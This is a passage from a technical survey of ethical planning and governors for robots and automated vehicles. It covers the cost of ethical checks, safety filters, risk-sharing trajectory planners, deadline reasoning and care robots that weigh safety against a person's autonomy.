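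The duty-based check takes time proportional to the length of the plan. "Hard" means co-NP-complete. A single shortened plan that avoids the harm is enough to rule out the original, and is quick to verify, but in the worst case every known method has to search a number of shortened plans that grows exponentially with the plan's length. A plan with 22 actions has 2²² = 4,194,304 versions, counting the full one. "As hard as planning" means PSPACE-complete, as symbolic planning itself is. These are worst cases, and many everyday plans may be much easier to check.

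A governor can therefore apply duty-based rules quickly to any plan it receives. Enforcing the utilitarian or Asimovian principle requires comparing a plan with everything else the robot could do (the feasible set F), so the governor would also have to do the planner's job. The Asimovian principle also permits no option in either trolley problem, because each choice allows a death that the other would have prevented. Bremner and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having their governor rank the options, so one ranked highest even if all were bad.

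*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) also ranks plans, using values in order of priority. In its example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. The robot can ask the person to move, then wait, or it can sound a loud horn. Its top value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. If its goal of arriving without delay ranks third, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, a setting moves that goal to second, and the robot sounds the horn. Near an operating theatre the horn is dangerous, so the robot asks there even when the delivery is urgent.

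Grandi and colleagues proved that comparing two given plans is easy but that deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. They concede that it may often be impossible in practice to guarantee that a robot has found the best plan.

### Writing a principle into the planning problem

Ethical rules can constrain the search without changes to the planner itself. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) proposed a wrapper that changes the problem and passes it to the user's existing planner. In their example, a care robot wants an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie and say that its owners will decommission it if he does not stay healthy. If the wrapper removes the lying action, the planner has to find a plan that does not use it.

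The group's later paper, *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, gives a procedure for each of three principles. For the duty-based principle, the program deletes every action that is bad in itself. For do-no-harm, it gives each bad fact a marker that switches on when one of the robot's actions produces that fact, and it requires the plan to end with no marked harm. For the utilitarian principle, it ranks every combination of facts from best to worst and has the planner try to reach each in turn. If the best reachable combination includes the robot's goal, the planner aims for that combination; otherwise, no permissible plan reaches the goal. With 20 true-or-false facts there are over a million combinations, so the utilitarian procedure suits only small problems.

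In the worked example, a railway conductor must decide whether to pull a lever. Under the do-no-harm principle, the planner tells the conductor to leave it alone, and the conductor asks why it did not choose to pull the lever. The program adds the requirement that the plan include pulling the lever and runs the planner again. This problem has no solution, because pulling the lever causes one death. The program then drops the principle, gets a plan that pulls the lever, and uses that plan to explain what is wrong with pulling it. Under the utilitarian principle, the problem with the added requirement does have a solution, because the state with one death scores 4 and the state with five scores −4.

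Any plan that solves the restricted problem is permissible, and if the restricted problem has no valid plan, the original problem has no permissible plan. The paper calls the second result "weak completeness".

But this result concerns only whether a plan exists, and a planner may run out of time before finding one that does. The plan it returns may also not be the least harmful. Under the duty-based principle, pulling the lever and leaving it alone are both permissible, so the planner may return either, although one person dies if the lever is pulled and five die if it is not. The result also covers only the actions in the model.

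The recipe for do-no-harm takes little computation because it uses a simpler definition of causing harm than Lindner and colleagues do, so the program doesn't have to work through millions of shortened plans. Under this definition, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact is true at the end and one of the plan's actions had it as an effect. The test may therefore attribute harm to the robot that would have been there anyway. If a room is already flooded and the robot opens a valve that would flood it, the flood counts as the robot's doing.

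### How much longer the search takes

*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a master's project at Freiburg, compared an ethical search directly with a check on finished plans. The test was a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat that the player could run over and trains that would crash into any crate left on the tracks. All the versions below except the ordinary planner applied do-no-harm. The times are for searches without a heuristic (an estimate of the distance to the goal).

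| Version | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner with no ethical rule | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| Exact ethical score at every step (fastest version) | 0.321 s | Over an hour |
| Check on finished plans only | 0.216 s | 851 s |
| Rough ethical score at every step, exact check at the end | 0.168 s | 744 s |

In both puzzles the ordinary planner found a five-step plan that killed the cat. The shortest permissible plan that any version found had 22 steps. Puzzle 4 also included a train crash that nobody could prevent, so almost every state contained some harm and the program had to work out each time whether the player had caused it.

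The version that checked only finished plans works like a governor that vetoes a plan and asks for another. It found a plan of the same length as the ethical searches did, but in puzzle 4 it rejected 4,673 plans first. The search produced its best-scoring plans first, so a governor that received only the first 50 would have vetoed them all. A separate check can therefore work if the planner keeps producing plans, but a robot may not have time for thousands of rejections.

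Putting the exact rule inside the search was worse than checking afterwards, because the program examined shortened versions of many unfinished plans that it never used. The rough score counted the bad facts in each state, regardless of who had caused them. On puzzles 3 and 4, using this score cut the time by 4% to 66% compared with checking alone, depending on the puzzle and on whether the search used a heuristic. The tests covered only four small puzzles, so they don't establish how large the saving would be on a robot.

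The project also showed that an ethical check can pass a plan that breaks the rule if the planning model is flawed. The model recorded each move together with its starting square, so if the program skipped one move, the later moves no longer applied. A shortened plan that should have prevented a train crash then appeared not to. Benninger wrote a corrected model, but the tests used the flawed one because the planner took 33 seconds to translate the corrected version, compared with 0.07 seconds for the original.

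### A constraint instead of a weight

The methods so far assume that every action has a certain result. Svegliato and colleagues allow for chance by choosing a policy, which specifies an action for every state the robot might end up in. Their model is a Markov decision process: each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and each step earns a reward for progress on the task. Write V(π) for the total reward that the robot can expect under policy π, and ρ(π) for a test that says whether the policy is moral. The robot's policy is the solution to

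maximize V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true.

Under this approach, no amount of progress towards the goal can make up for failing the test, whereas in the Bristol group's 2014 formula enough progress could outweigh somebody's safety. The problem can be solved with linear programming, a standard method. The unknowns are how often the robot can expect to take each action in each state. The ethical rule adds one or more constraints on those unknowns, so the method considers every policy in the model.

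Svegliato and colleagues wrote three simplified tests, each based on an ethical theory. The divine command theory test requires that the robot have no chance of entering a forbidden state. The prima facie duties test assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and requires the expected total to stay within a tolerance. The virtue ethics test allows an action only if a moral exemplar took it in the same state.

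They tried these on a simulated car driving through a city. Pedestrian traffic was light 80% of the time and heavy the rest, and the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. They define the price of morality as the largest loss in task value, over all states, compared with a car that follows no ethical rules. Because the rewards reflected driving time, this loss is roughly the driving time that the ethical rules add.

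| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the limit | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Also go below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 12.0% | 11.8% | 21.4% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Also avoid highways, the school and the college | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

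Copying cautious drivers reduced the car's performance exactly as much as the stricter set of forbidden states, because both led the car to choose the same speeds. The details a designer writes into a test seem to matter more than the theory behind it. The tolerance for neglected duties also limited average neglect. With a tolerance of 9, the car's policy for the first road was to sometimes exceed the speed limit when pedestrian traffic was light, and to drive at the speed limit when it was heavy.

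The group also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the car both by writing duties with a tolerance and by adjusting rewards. The car could break a speed rule at most once per trip on average, and could never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Every policy written with duties met these requirements and was as fast as possible, while most of those written with rewards either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with rewards. These results support keeping ethics out of a weighted sum, but the sample was small, and the task suited the duties test, which can express "at most once on average" directly.

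If no policy passes the test, the problem has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the rules or the model, which is sensible before a robot is deployed. A robot that encounters this problem after deployment would need some other way to choose the least bad action.

### Several moral theories at once

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that returns a least bad policy and can use several moral theories when people disagree about which is right. For each possible outcome of a policy, the planner counts an objection from each theory under which another policy turned out better and had also looked better beforehand. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it, adds up the results and picks the policy with the lowest total. People can also rank the theories, so that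 a higher one blocks objections from those below it.

In the test case, a diabetic man named Hal has lost his insulin and won't get more for 200 minutes. He has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but she would have a 10% chance of dying in every ten minutes without it. Hal can wait, or he can go to her house, where he might take the insulin and leave money for it.

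If Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally, the planner chooses to steal, with an objection score of 0.109. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal has to wait at home, because stealing would put her at some risk. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises the score to 0.237 but doesn't change the decision. Whoever has to approve the system can see the conflict in the scores, which a pass-or-fail test would hide.

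Each run took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, but this problem has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the running time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

They also noticed that a planner can keep doing good deeds and never finish its task. For example, a system that manages a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company went bankrupt. They therefore added a budget that limits how much the robot can spend before reaching its goal. Someone has to set that budget, and their choice limits how much good the robot can do along the way.

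### Rules drafted by a language model

In all these methods, somebody has to write the rules in a form that a planner can use. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model for part of that work. The user supplies the planning problem and some broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy. The model generates specific rules, with an explanation of why each one applies. The user then corrects the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model turns the corrected rules and ratings into code, which the user also checks. An ordinary planner then produces one plan with the rules and one without, so that the user can compare them.

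The same principle can lead to different rules in different situations. For example, an unauthorized shortcut may be justified when a passenger needs urgent medical care but not on a leisure trip. A fixed list of rules would need an entry for each case.

The planner receives the rules as action costs, which discourage actions but don't forbid them. It can therefore return a plan even when every option breaks some rule, but users lose the guarantee that any plan it returns is permissible. In an earlier evaluation of the method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open language model, the drafted rules scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning, and 82.2% of attempts to generate code succeeded. Newer models would probably do better. But a rule can be very similar to the right one and still omit an important exception, so the user's review matters more than either figure. That review requires some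 knowledge of planning languages, which Zhong and colleagues admit most intended users are unlikely to have.

### Inside the planner, outside it, or both

Applying ethical rules during the search makes a planner less likely to miss permissible plans. An exhaustive ethical search finds a permissible plan whenever the model contains one, while a governor that only vetoes depends on the planner to propose one. This advantage shrinks when the search has to stop early, because it may not reach the permissible plans. Neither approach can find plans that use actions missing from the model.

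Some ethical rules slow planning far more than others. Deleting forbidden actions adds almost no time and may even shorten the search, whereas do-no-harm turned a search that took milliseconds into one that took more than 12 minutes. A policy like the simulated car's takes time to compute, but the robot can compute it in advance and then look up each action. This works if the designers can list the possible states beforehand, which is hard when people are walking around the robot.

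One advantage of a separate governor is that it can check plans independently. When the rules are part of the planner's model, a mistake in the model can cause the planner both to produce a bad plan and to accept it, as could have happened in the Sokoban puzzles. A governor with its own map and sensor data might catch the mistake. This second check is quick for duty-based rules, but for utilitarian rules the governor would have to repeat the planning.

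Vanderelst and Winfield hoped that designers could reuse one ethical layer on many robots. Krarup and colleagues proposed a wrapper that offers similar reuse because it leaves the planner unchanged, but it works only with planners that read symbolic models. Many robots move by sampling paths or control signals and have no list of actions to edit. A governor can still check what such a robot is about to do if it can predict the outcome. The evidence for ethical search comes from puzzles, simulations and worked examples, while the Bristol governors have run on real robots.

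A designer can use both. The planner can use rules that are quick to check to steer towards acceptable plans, and the governor can apply the full rules to the result. The fastest ethical version in Benninger's harder puzzles did this within a single program. On a robot, the governor could also use fresh sensor data to catch a plan that has become dangerous since the planner made it because somebody has stepped in the way.

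How much the second check adds depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose mistakes in the planner's model make 5% of its plans impermissible, and a governor with separate data catches nine out of ten of these. About 0.5% of the plans that reach the motors would then be impermissible. A governor that used the planner's model would repeat its mistakes, and the figure would stay at 5%. Two different checks will also reject more good plans than one, which makes a notice like Arkin's, naming the violated rule, more useful to the planner.

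## Choosing under a deadline: safety filters and road vehicles, 2018 to 2026

A planner and a governor can choose the right action too late for it to help. When a search may not finish in time, a robot can act on the best option found so far, take a fallback action, or slow down to allow more time for the search. Control engineers have worked mostly on fallbacks, because a simple fallback is easier to verify than a complex planner.

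### A backup that can take over

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. A system installed on the jets less than two years earlier detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce safety filters, which pass on a controller's command if it is safe and otherwise replace it with a safe one. The controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else, because the filter examines only the commands and the state of the machine.

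One common design is the Simplex architecture, which, according to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which works as follows:

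1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the machine one time step later.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller's command goes to the motors.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time. Engineers can try to calculate the safe set in advance. If that is too hard, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it works. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that sets guaranteed to stay safe forever usually take too much computation for real-time use.

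Engineers often call a filter a shield when it protects a policy that is still learning by trial and error. Some shields correct a command instead of switching controllers. *SEO* (2023) describes a shield for driving that uses the distance and angle to an obstacle to decide whether to correct a steering command. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes switching to a backup controller in systems that use deep learning. The backup typically just halts the machine, and engineers have to design the switching rule for each use.

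### Planning the way out before each step

A predictive safety filter generally checks a proposed command by searching for further commands that would then bring the robot to a safe state, such as a standstill. If it finds them, it allows the proposed command and stores the further commands as a fallback. If not, it changes the proposed command as little as possible, or carries out the next part of the fallback stored one step earlier. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) presents such filters as a way to let learned controllers and people operate safety-critical systems, and demonstrates one on a driver-assistance task.

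Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 11.5 m away, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Driving on for one step would leave 10.5 m, so the filter allows it. Another step would leave only 9.5 m, so the filter brakes and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle. The filter already has a braking plan, so it doesn't depend on a search succeeding at the critical moment.

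Emam and Gerdts (2025), in *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, apply this idea to deadlines. One loop in their vehicle's software searches for the best path, while an independent loop prepares a trajectory that stops the vehicle. If the first loop runs out of time, the vehicle follows the second loop's trajectory.

### What the guarantee covers

A verified filter guarantees that a mathematical model of the machine stays safe for all time, whatever the controller proposes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the real machine differs significantly from the model. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adds a limit on the robot's perception error. The robot switches to its fallback when the error exceeds this limit, so a lower limit makes it abandon its task more often.

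People are hard to fit into such models. Emam and Gerdts assume that the vehicle knows where every obstacle is, and they suggest a constant-velocity model for pedestrians, which fails when a pedestrian turns round. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) notes that some extensions of Simplex work only for systems without randomness. The paper's own fallback, designed for random systems, maximizes the probability of staying safe but cannot guarantee safety.

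"Safe" also covers less than an ethical governor must consider. A filter enforces fixed limits and otherwise stays close to the controller's command, so it does not look for the least harmful action. In the opening case, a filter that only prevented collisions would let the robot walk to B while the person walked into the hazard.

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it is not always possible or safe. An F-16 cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Road vehicles are normally meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing on the hard shoulder, but a car in the fast lane has to cross traffic to get there. The fallback in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Its monitor also rejects commands that would make the trip impossible to complete. The system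 in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes if none of its trajectories passes a safety check, but the paper acknowledges that this braking does not carry the same assurance as a trajectory that has passed.

When every fallback may hurt somebody, the robot has to compare options, and that takes a search.

### Sharing risk among road users

The best-documented ethical search for road vehicles comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that repeats four steps:

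1. It generates a set of trajectories for the next 2 seconds. They end at different speeds and different distances to the side of a reference path, and smooth curves connect them to the car's present position. For each trajectory, the planner estimates the risk to every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: valid, too risky, leading to a collision, and physically impossible.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that has any.
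4. The car starts to follow the cheapest one, and the planner begins again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The group deliberately left out age and gender.

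The planner always selects a trajectory. If none is valid, it takes the one with the lowest risk and ignores comfort and progress. Otherwise it adds risk, comfort and progress together, so progress can outweigh some risk, but only below a threshold called the maximum acceptable risk.

The risk part of the cost combines several principles. One minimizes the average risk, another minimizes differences in risk between people, and a third minimizes the worst possible injury, however unlikely. In an invented example, a car has to pass between a truck and a cyclist. If it passes near the cyclist, the passenger's risk is 0.001 and the cyclist's is 0.012. If it passes near the truck, the passenger's risk is 0.010 and the cyclist's is 0.004. Passing near the cyclist gives the lower average (0.0065 against 0.0070), but passing near the truck gives the smaller difference (0.006 against 0.011). If only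 these two principles count, the choice depends on their weights, and the car passes near the truck when the difference has more than a tenth of the weight of the average.

A fourth principle gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The group could not test it, because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

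### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The 2022 paper gave the principles equal weights. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, took the weights from an online survey in which 247 people chose between ways of dividing risk between two strangers. The average weights were 0.53 for average risk, 0.35 for the worst injury and 0.12 for equality. The sample was not representative.

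The table gives the total harm from collisions in 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them designed to be dangerous. The selfish version minimized only the car's own risk, and the ordinary version ignored risk.

| Harm to | Ethical | Selfish | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automated car | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
| Everyone else | 4.23 | 3.16 | 8.63 |
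| Total | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

Considering risk at all made the biggest difference, nearly halving total harm. The ethical version caused only 2% less harm overall than the selfish one, but harm to vulnerable people was 56% lower, while harm to the automated car and to people in other vehicles was higher. Geisslinger emphasizes the shift from vulnerable people to the automated car, but by these figures the increase for other vehicles was twice as large (1.07 against 0.51). Accidents were few, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Geisslinger and colleagues had earlier found that, with equal weights, the ethical and selfish versions caused similar harm to other road users.

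The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect than the choice between ethical and selfish costs. The figures above are for planners without such a limit. Adding a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the ethical version cut the total from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger explains that slowing down or stopping can cause accidents when the other vehicles do not react. Real drivers would usually react, so the simulation probably overstates this danger.

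The threshold can also change which manoeuvre a car chooses. In one test, a car came up behind a slow scooter while trucks approached in the other lane. It overtook when there was no threshold but stayed behind with a threshold of 10⁻⁷, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking. The planner had to look 2 seconds ahead for this to work, because a 1-second horizon, which takes less computing, was too short to assess the risk of overtaking properly.

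### How long the ethical search takes

Geisslinger timed a prototype written in Python on one core of a laptop processor. The ordinary planner needed about 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory. Assessing risk added 1.3 ms, and assessing responsibility added 0.3 ms. Predicting the movements of five road users took another 85 ms per cycle, and calculating where they could legally go took 22 ms. For n trajectories, the total is roughly

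107 + 2.7n milliseconds.

That comes to 175 ms for 25 trajectories and 782 ms for 250. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.4 m in 175 ms and 10.9 m in 782 ms. If the car had to replan every 100 ms, the prototype would miss the deadline before it examined any trajectories.

The ethical formula itself takes only about 0.1% of the added computing time per trajectory. Estimating collisions and harm takes nearly all the rest. The ordinary planner could examine about 245 trajectories in the time the full method takes to examine 100. A designer with a fixed deadline therefore has to choose between examining fewer trajectories carefully and examining more of them roughly.

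This choice did not arise in the simulations. According to the group's code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. Geisslinger reports around a million planning steps, so each step takes about 1.7 seconds of one thread's time, including the simulation and record-keeping. The simulated traffic must have waited for the planner. The harm figures therefore come from a planner that had time to finish, and don't show what it would choose on a road. A compiled version that examined trajectories in parallel would be much faster, and Geisslinger planned to put the main functions on the university's research vehicle.

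### Whose view of the risk

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have a good view of the gap, but the other driver doesn't see it coming. The researchers built a planner that also estimates how well others can predict the car, and ran it in 683 simulated scenarios.

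When the planner gave the others' point of view the same weight as the car's own, the car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than when the planner considered only the car's, and the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the others' point of view gave the worst overall result, because it exposed the car to so much risk. The car merged into a narrower gap when others could predict it well, so considering them did not always slow it down. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the others' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage.

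Another approach does most of the computing before the journey. A trained policy can respond quickly because it does not have to compare hundreds of trajectories on the road. The policy in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) learned to stay behind a cyclist when the oncoming lane was congested. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trains a policy on human judgements and evaluates it on 200 collision scenarios. It compares a utilitarian version with a Kantian one and reports that one theory is harder to learn than the other. A trained policy can still fail in situations unlike its training, so it needs a shield or a governor, and the governor must also meet a deadline.

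*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) keeps the supervisor separate. It scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each person or group with a stake in it. The example is overtaking on a two-way road. *AutoAgent0* limits how often the car has to choose. Once a recovery manoeuvre has passed its check, the car keeps to it unless a hazard appears or the manoeuvre stalls. The Bristol e-puck, which dithered between two rescues, had no such rule.

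### When more search is worth the delay

Metareasoning is the study of how machines should divide their time between thinking and acting. Much of it concerns anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they are interrupted and tend to improve it if they run longer. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) defines the central concept, the value of a computation, as the improvement it brings to the solution minus the cost of the computation. A robot should keep planning while this value is positive.

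Suppose a governor's best option so far carries a 10% risk of harm. Further search has a 60% chance of finding an option with a 2% risk, and if it fails, the first option is still available. Ignoring the delay, the expected risk after searching is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

If the delay adds 3 percentage points because a person gets closer to the hazard, the total is 8.2%. That is less than 10%, so the robot should search. If the delay adds 6 points, the total is 11.2%, so it should act. The break-even point is 4.8 points. In general, searching is worthwhile if

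(chance of success) × (reduction in risk) > (risk added by the delay).

The added risk depends on the robot as well as the hazard. A delay of one decision cycle matters more for the Bristol humanoid, which decided once a second, than for a car that decides ten times a second. A robot may wait even longer for a plan from a language model.

The risk of delay also changes over time. A car travelling at 10 m/s that needs 10 m to stop, with an obstacle 30 m ahead, has 2 seconds to search for a trajectory before it must brake, enough for the Munich prototype to examine 250 trajectories twice. Delay adds little risk during those 2 seconds if braking is safe, but the risk rises steeply afterwards. A safety filter can enforce this deadline by braking at the last safe moment, whether or not the search has finished. Slowing to 5 m/s at the start would cut the stopping distance to 2.5 m and leave more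 time to search.

### Where the estimates come from

A governor that simulates outcomes already has an estimate of its best option's risk. It could estimate how much delay would increase that risk by simulating the same option with a later start. The chance of finding something better is harder to estimate, because it concerns options that nobody has examined. Engineers could run the planner on recorded situations with 25, 100 and 250 trajectories, and note how often the longer lists contained a less harmful option. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) addresses when to stop planning in motion planning generally. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) models the choice between thinking and acting as a decision process, but solving it also takes time. According to *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, the value of a computation is so hard to calculate that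 researchers have mostly looked for approximations.

An estimation error does damage only if it changes the decision. When delay adds 3 percentage points of risk, searching is right as long as the chance of success is above 37.5%, so a governor that estimates 60% when the truth is 45% still chooses correctly. If the true chance is 30%, the same estimate leads to a risk of 10.6% instead of the 10% from acting immediately. Underestimating the delay's added risk as 3 points when it is 6 does more damage, raising the total risk from 10% to 11.2%. The opposite mistake makes the robot act at 10% risk when searching would have lowered it to 8.2%.

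Searching is riskier if the robot can lose its first option in the meantime. Suppose somebody has blocked the original path by the time a search fails, and the next best option carries a 25% risk. Including the 3 percentage points added by the delay, the expected risk of searching is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 25% + 3% = 14.2%.

A governor that never revises its estimates may also search for too long. After one failed search, acting carries a risk of 13%, because the delay has added 3 points. If the governor keeps its estimated chance of success at 60%, another search appears to reduce the risk to 11.2%, and the same calculation will favor a third search and a fourth. But a failed search is evidence that there may be nothing to find. If the governor lowers its estimate to 30%, another search would raise the risk to 13.6%, so the robot should act.

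The calculation also adds together risks that different people may bear. If the 10% risk is to a passenger and the delay endangers a pedestrian, searching lowers the total risk by reducing the passenger's to 5.2%, but it raises the pedestrian's by 3 percentage points. The Munich group's equality principle could apply to this decision too, but their planner examines a fixed number of trajectories in every cycle, so it never decides whether to keep searching.

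## Overriding people as well as planners: care and home robots, 2015 to 2024

In a home or a care home, the danger often comes from something a person has decided to do, such as skipping a pill or locking everyone out of the bathroom. If a governor intervenes, it overrides the person as well as the robot's planner. The Bristol humanoid did this in 2019, when it delayed obeying an order so it could keep the person away from a hazard. This conflict is routine for care robots because their users are often frail and sometimes confused, but are still adults with a right to run their own lives.

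### A mediator between patient and carer

Parkinson's disease can take away control of the facial muscles and leave a person with a blank expression. Carers then misread what the patient feels and may treat the patient with less respect. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator* (2015), Shim and Arkin adapted the Georgia Tech governor to protect the dignity of both patient and carer.

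The military governor checked a proposed attack, and its main output was permission to fire. The new governor monitors a therapy session instead of checking proposals, and it acts only when somebody breaks a rule. Like the military governor, it turns sensor data into logical statements and compares them with stored rules, but each broken rule triggers an action, usually a remark with a gesture. If the same problem continues, the governor stops using remarks that have not worked.

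Five of the six rules apply only to the patient, who must not yell, swear, interrupt, stay silent for too long, or leave the seat before the session ends. The sixth, which has the highest priority, is that patient and carer must both be safe. A carer who talks over the patient therefore breaks no rule, which is odd for a robot meant to protect patients from being misjudged. The rules about anger come partly from a manual on treating substance abuse. Parkinson's disease tends to soften the voice, so a symptom could trigger the rule about silence.

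Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes a companion component that does observe the carer. When it detects a gap between the patient's shame and the carer's empathy, it responds with body language. The governor is for more extreme situations.

The rule about leaving shows how a governor can work against a person's choice without using force. If the seat sensor detects nobody for long enough, the robot asks the patient to come back or to follow it to the therapy area. The patient can still walk out, but the rule treats leaving as a failure to meet an obligation, and the robot has no scripted question about why the patient wants to go.

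An occupational therapy specialist reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's remarks should not blame patients, so Shim and Arkin revised them. In 2017 the group put the governor on a humanoid robot and interviewed people aged 60 or over about videos of its interventions. Pettinati and Arkin later designed a robot that picks an intervention for the most urgent problem between patient and carer.

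### What a simulation cannot predict

Dennis and Fisher's example of a smoker shows where intervention should stop. A home robot should inform the smoker and then leave them alone, whereas a consequence engine that always chose the least dangerous outcome for the person would hide the cigarettes.

The engine's simulation can predict a collision or a fall, but Dennis and Fisher point out that it detects threats to autonomy poorly. It is not much better at detecting threats to privacy among small groups such as families and health workers. To respect a person's wishes, the robot has to find out what they are and how strongly the person holds them, which may mean asking the person.

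Dennis and Fisher therefore proposed several "evidential reasoners", each assessing one ethical concern by whatever method suits it, and an arbiter that decides between them. For example, a safety reasoner could run simulations, while an autonomy reasoner could rely on what the person had said.

### Safety against autonomy on a radioactive floor

*Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022), by Cardoso, Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher, turned this proposal into reusable software. When the robot faces an ethical decision, each reasoner suggests one action with a score or a recommendation, and the arbiter chooses among them. Because the options come only from the reasoners, an arbiter with two reasoners has at most two actions to choose from, even if the robot could carry out more.

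In one case study, a simulated person walks around a grid on which some squares have low, medium or high radiation. The safety reasoner suggests that the robot approach or warn the person, while the autonomy reasoner suggests that it stay put or move away. If the robot is beside the person for more than three steps in a row, the program counts them as annoyed, and the autonomy reasoner's scores go up.

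Suppose an annoyed person is close to a high-radiation square and the robot is not beside them. The safety reasoner suggests approaching and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, each with a score of 3. The arbiter multiplies each score by a weight. With the published weights of 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy, approaching wins by 3.6 to 3. If a designer raised the weight on autonomy to 1.5, staying put would win by 4.5 to 3.6.

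Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps under various weights. More weight on autonomy led the person into radiation more often, particularly into the most dangerous squares when autonomy was the only consideration. Beyond a certain point, more weight on safety annoyed the person more often without reducing their exposure, because warnings already scored high enough to win. The measure of autonomy is limited, though, because it depends on how close the robot stands, and a real person might enjoy the company but resent the warnings.

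In the second case study, which uses a different kind of arbiter, a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Four reasoners each suggest one action and mark it yes, no or maybe. The possible suggestions are telling the authorities (legal), telling the parents (safety), warning the teenager (privacy) and logging the event (reliability). The first time, the parents are out and no law prohibits the smoking. Only the privacy reasoner returns a yes, so the house warns the teenager.

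Suppose the teenager smokes again in a country that bans smoking by minors, with the parents still out and only a little smoke. The legal reasoner now returns a yes and the others return a maybe, so the house reports the teenager to the authorities. Safety ranks highest of the four concerns, but this arbiter uses the ranking only when no reasoner returns a yes. An arbiter that applied the ranking first would tell the parents instead.

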